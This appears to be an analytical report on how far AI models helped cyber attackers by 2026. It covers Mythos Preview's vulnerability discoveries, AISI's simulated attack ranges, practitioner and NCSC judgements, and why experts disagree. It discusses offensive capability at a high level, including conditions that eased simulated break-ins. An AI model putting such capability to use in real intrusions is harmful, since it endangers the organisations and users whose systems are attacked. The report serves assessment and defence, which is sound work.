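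Guo and colleagues found that most AI attacks on software had happened only in research settings, while AI-assisted phishing and voice imitation were already common. Defenders used AI to detect attacks but rarely to rank vulnerabilities by urgency or fix them. The researchers therefore argued that attackers would gain more in the short term. In the longer term, they thought better risk assessment, AI-based defences and safer software design could shift the advantage to defenders.

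Repeating this exercise every year would help measure the pace, because a step that moved from research papers to large-scale use would show progress that test scores don't capture. Part of the 2025 version is already out of date. Guo and colleagues left out the discovery of flaws in cryptographic protocols as "currently beyond AI's capabilities", but in July 2026 Mythos Preview found its attack on the signature scheme HAWK. This suggests that AI was much closer to doing this kind of mathematical work than they had assumed.

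Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, also expects attackers to benefit more. He argued in September that AI-enabled attacks would probably grow because defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

Most of the 42 survey respondents agree with Chismon and with Guo and colleagues on the direction, but nobody has measured it. AISI's time horizons cover mostly offensive skills, and the number of flaws defenders fix can't be compared with a figure for attackers, who don't publish theirs. None of the three says when the "short term" ends, so their prediction will be hard to check.

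### The dispute over Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic warned that Mythos Preview had found thousands of vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Officials in several countries met with banks to assess the danger, and by early May the White House was considering rules for the release of new models.

In a 20 May report, published by Insurance Journal as *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Reuters found that security practitioners were calmer. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, described "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". He considered Mythos a real technical advance but thought the reaction to it went well beyond what anyone knew about its likely effect in the field.

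One argument for calm was that finding bugs had already become easy. A vulnerability researcher with early access to Mythos told Reuters that AI had been finding more bugs than people could deal with "for months if not years". Mozilla's figures partly support this. The number of security bugs fixed in Firefox had already risen in February, before Mythos Preview was announced, but it rose far more in April. Mythos Preview was also far ahead of every publicly available model on ExploitBench at turning known flaws into working exploits. The researcher acknowledged that Mythos also needed less detailed instructions than earlier models. That makes attacks easier for people with little training.

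The researcher thought the real bottleneck was checking, prioritising and fixing bugs without breaking the software. Later results support this view. By November, maintainers had published fixes for only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. But this bottleneck offers little reassurance, because an attacker may need only one exploitable flaw, and slow repairs leave more of them unfixed.

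Evans's doubts about the field were better founded. AISI's evidence at the time came mainly from The Last Ones, a simulated network with no defenders. Its later tests on better-protected networks partly support him. Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, completed the Doing Life range in only 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy. But GPT-6 Astra, released four months after his remarks, solved Zero Energy in every run it completed.

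Even those runs don't fully address Evans's point, because the network had no security team. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists other conditions that may have helped the models. AISI had turned off some Windows protections, including one for stored login details, because they didn't work well in the simulation. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

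Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cybersecurity official who now works at the security firm Halcyon, told Reuters that most threats still didn't involve AI. She said criminals had become very good without it, with some ransomware attacks taking less than an hour. Test scores can't show whether she is right, because they measure what a model can do, not whether criminals need it. In the US catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, the time attackers took to exploit new flaws showed no trend between 2022 and 2026, which is consistent with her view.

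Reuters also reported that Mythos's computing demands limited who could use it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected open-source and Chinese developers to reproduce its cyber abilities within six to twelve months, or between October 2026 and April 2027, according to Axios' *New AI tools speed up known hacking tactics, early testers say*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5, came out early in that period, although Moonshot AI had deliberately weakened Kimi's ability to write exploits.

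The calmer practitioners were right that Mythos would not cause an immediate surge in attacks, since officials had still seen none by September. But governments also have to prepare for the following year's models, and new rules take months to write. Part of the "communication gap" arose because practitioners were mostly talking about what attackers could do with Mythos that spring, while policymakers were also worrying about later models.

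### Practitioners' views before and after using the models

In October 2025, half a year before Mythos Preview, Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron wrote in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that AI agents were improving at all phases of an attack "faster than most of us expected". The essay, published on Schneier on Security, doesn't specify how fast security experts had expected progress to be, so the size of their error is unknown.

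The three based their view on events from that summer. For example, the AI company XBOW had reached the top of a US leaderboard for reporting vulnerabilities after submitting more than 1,000 in a few months. They also cited the 54 vulnerabilities found in the final of DARPA's contest, but this example was weaker than they thought because the organisers had planted the vulnerabilities, which the three described as new.

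They also wrote that AI agents rivalled and sometimes surpassed elite hackers in sophistication, a stronger claim than measurements at the time supported. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month before, had an 80% time horizon of only 16 minutes in AISI's measurements. The essay is more convincing on speed and scale, because an agent with modest skills can still be dangerous if it works faster than a person or attacks many targets at once.

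Schneier later denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. This is consistent with his earlier view, since AI as a whole can advance quickly without one company being far ahead.

The table lists what practitioners said in spring 2026 and what they based it on. The April statements come from Axios' report on early testers. Evans's May remark comes from Reuters, and the other two come from Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention*.

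| Who | When | Experience with the models | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Rubin, Illumio | April | Conversations with others in the industry | Defenders who work at human speed will lose |
| Isaac Evans, Semgrep | April | Tested OpenAI's cyber model with a grant from OpenAI | It sees through its own errors better than earlier models |
| Isaac Evans, Semgrep | May | Not specified for Mythos | Mythos is a real advance, but the reaction is excessive |
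| Palo Alto Networks | May | Searched its own products with Anthropic's and OpenAI's models | 75 bugs, compared with the usual 5 to 10 a month |
| Daniel Stenberg, curl | May | Reviewed Mythos's findings about curl | One low-severity bug and several false positives |

Evans sounded impressed in April, when he was describing how a model behaved, and sceptical in May, when he was describing how governments had reacted to one. Quoting only one of these remarks would give a misleading impression of his views.

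Other early testers told Axios in April that the new models had improved mainly in speed, scale and the ability to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and were not radically more capable than the previous generation. By May, several companies had found that the models worked best alongside experienced researchers. The networking equipment maker Cisco warned that a frontier model's claims about vulnerabilities are "wrong at a rate that makes unreviewed output worthless".

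How often the models are wrong depends a great deal on the code. At Palo Alto Networks, about 30% of the findings were false positives, and the rate fell as the company adapted the model to its products. Curl's developers have reached a decision on 25 reports from Anthropic's scanning service and confirmed only six. A security engineer at Palo Alto Networks and a curl maintainer could therefore have very different opinions of AI even if they were using equally good models.

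Complaints can also increase while the tools get better. WICPA (2026), an accountants' association, summarises a survey of IT and security professionals by the security training company SANS Institute. In a year, the share who actively used AI in their security strategy rose from 50% to 78%, and the share who reported significant shortcomings in detecting and responding to threats rose from 45% to 63%. If the second pair of figures covers all respondents, but only AI users could report shortcomings, then the rate among users fell from 90% to 81%, and wider use of AI could explain the whole increase in complaints. If those figures cover only users, the rate did rise, though people may also have begun giving AI harder work.

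### Official warnings in Britain

The NCSC has published its view of AI several times since 2024. Its January 2024 assessment covered the next two years and assumed no significant breakthrough in transformative AI. It said that such a breakthrough could have significant implications for the development of zero-day exploits. The assumption arguably held, but narrowly, because Mythos Preview appeared about three months after the two years ended.

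In its May 2025 assessment, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that AI tools would give a wider range of state and non-state groups the means to break into systems. On the scale British intelligence uses, the phrase means a probability of roughly 80 to 90%.

Warnings became more urgent in 2026. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform cyber operations and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 3 November Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said there was a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Officials pointed to the number of flaws that software makers were fixing, including more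 than a thousand in the Linux kernel in one month. But experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation.

Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) explains in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models, together with software originally written for security testing. They exploited only familiar weaknesses, and their tools did not let them do anything a typical attacker could not do before.

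The two November statements can both be true, because the number of attackers using AI can grow without the total number of attacks rising if some attackers switch to it from older tools. The NCSC may also have become better at recognising AI-assisted attacks. The statement that calls the growth "marked" doesn't give a rate.

On 1 December, after AISI published its Zero Energy results, the NCSC described them as part of a "major step change" in AI's offensive capability. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes its more specific judgements. The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of its recommended standards. It says such attacks would probably be detectable, and warns against treating the results as proof that AI can reliably defeat any well-protected organisation.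 It also thinks any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

"Step change" fairly describes the scores on Zero Energy, though a moderate improvement in ability could have produced them. The NCSC helped AISI design the range and drew on AISI's results in its judgement. Its statement therefore offers an expert view of what the results mean for real networks, but it is not independent evidence that progress has accelerated.

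In its December statement, the NCSC said it expects open models to reach comparable capability during 2027, based on AISI's estimate of how far they lag behind the frontier. That forecast can be checked later. The claim that the models could break into "a proportion" of British networks is much harder to test, because a proportion could be as small as 2%.

### Why informed people disagree

Few people could try the strongest models in the spring of 2026, because Anthropic and OpenAI limited them to vetted partners. Many officials had to rely on what the developers told them. For instance, *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre, bases part of its description of Mythos Preview on Anthropic's own account. Cybersecurity Dive lists the US government's inability to verify AI companies' claims among the American survey's key findings, and one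 respondent described policymakers as poorly equipped to tell hype from technical reality.

Not everyone with access sees the same performance. Anthony Grieco, Cisco's chief security officer, told Reuters that a company without enough computing power and a good scaffold is like a cyclist in a Formula One car, who might manage to drive it in a straight line. Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks expects attackers to have less trouble, because they already know how attacks work. If he is right, defenders' first impressions of a model understate how useful it would be to a skilled criminal.

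Most of the people quoted in these debates have a commercial interest in them. AI companies benefit when customers think their models are powerful. Security companies benefit when customers are frightened, but also when customers believe the models need expert supervision, which those companies can provide. Evans had accepted a grant from OpenAI and still criticised the alarm over Mythos. Commercial interest can bias a judgement in either direction, so readers can't tell which way to correct for it just by knowing it exists. Counts that outsiders can check, such as Mozilla's, are more useful than a company's general impression.

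Opinions also go out of date quickly. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, an opinion formed six months ago is based on models that could handle tasks less than half as long as today's. Mythos Preview improved between AISI's tests in April and May, so two people who tried it may have used different versions.

Research on how criminals use AI can also become outdated. Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* reports a study of cybercrime forums that Ben Collier of the University of Edinburgh presented in 2026. The study found that most forum members lacked the basic technical skills to use AI effectively for crime, and that many used it for routine administration instead. But it covers only the period from ChatGPT's release to the end of 2025. In RAND's later tests, AI agents completed whole attack chains from prompts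 that contained no meaningful security knowledge, so a lack of skill may now be less of an obstacle.

People in different jobs also notice progress at different times. AISI's testers saw a model complete a full simulated attack in April 2026, and Mozilla's developers fixed a record number of bugs the same month. The NCSC says AI-assisted attacks began to rise only in September. So an incident responder could have accurately said in August that AI had changed little, while colleagues who fixed vulnerabilities had been dealing with the change since spring.
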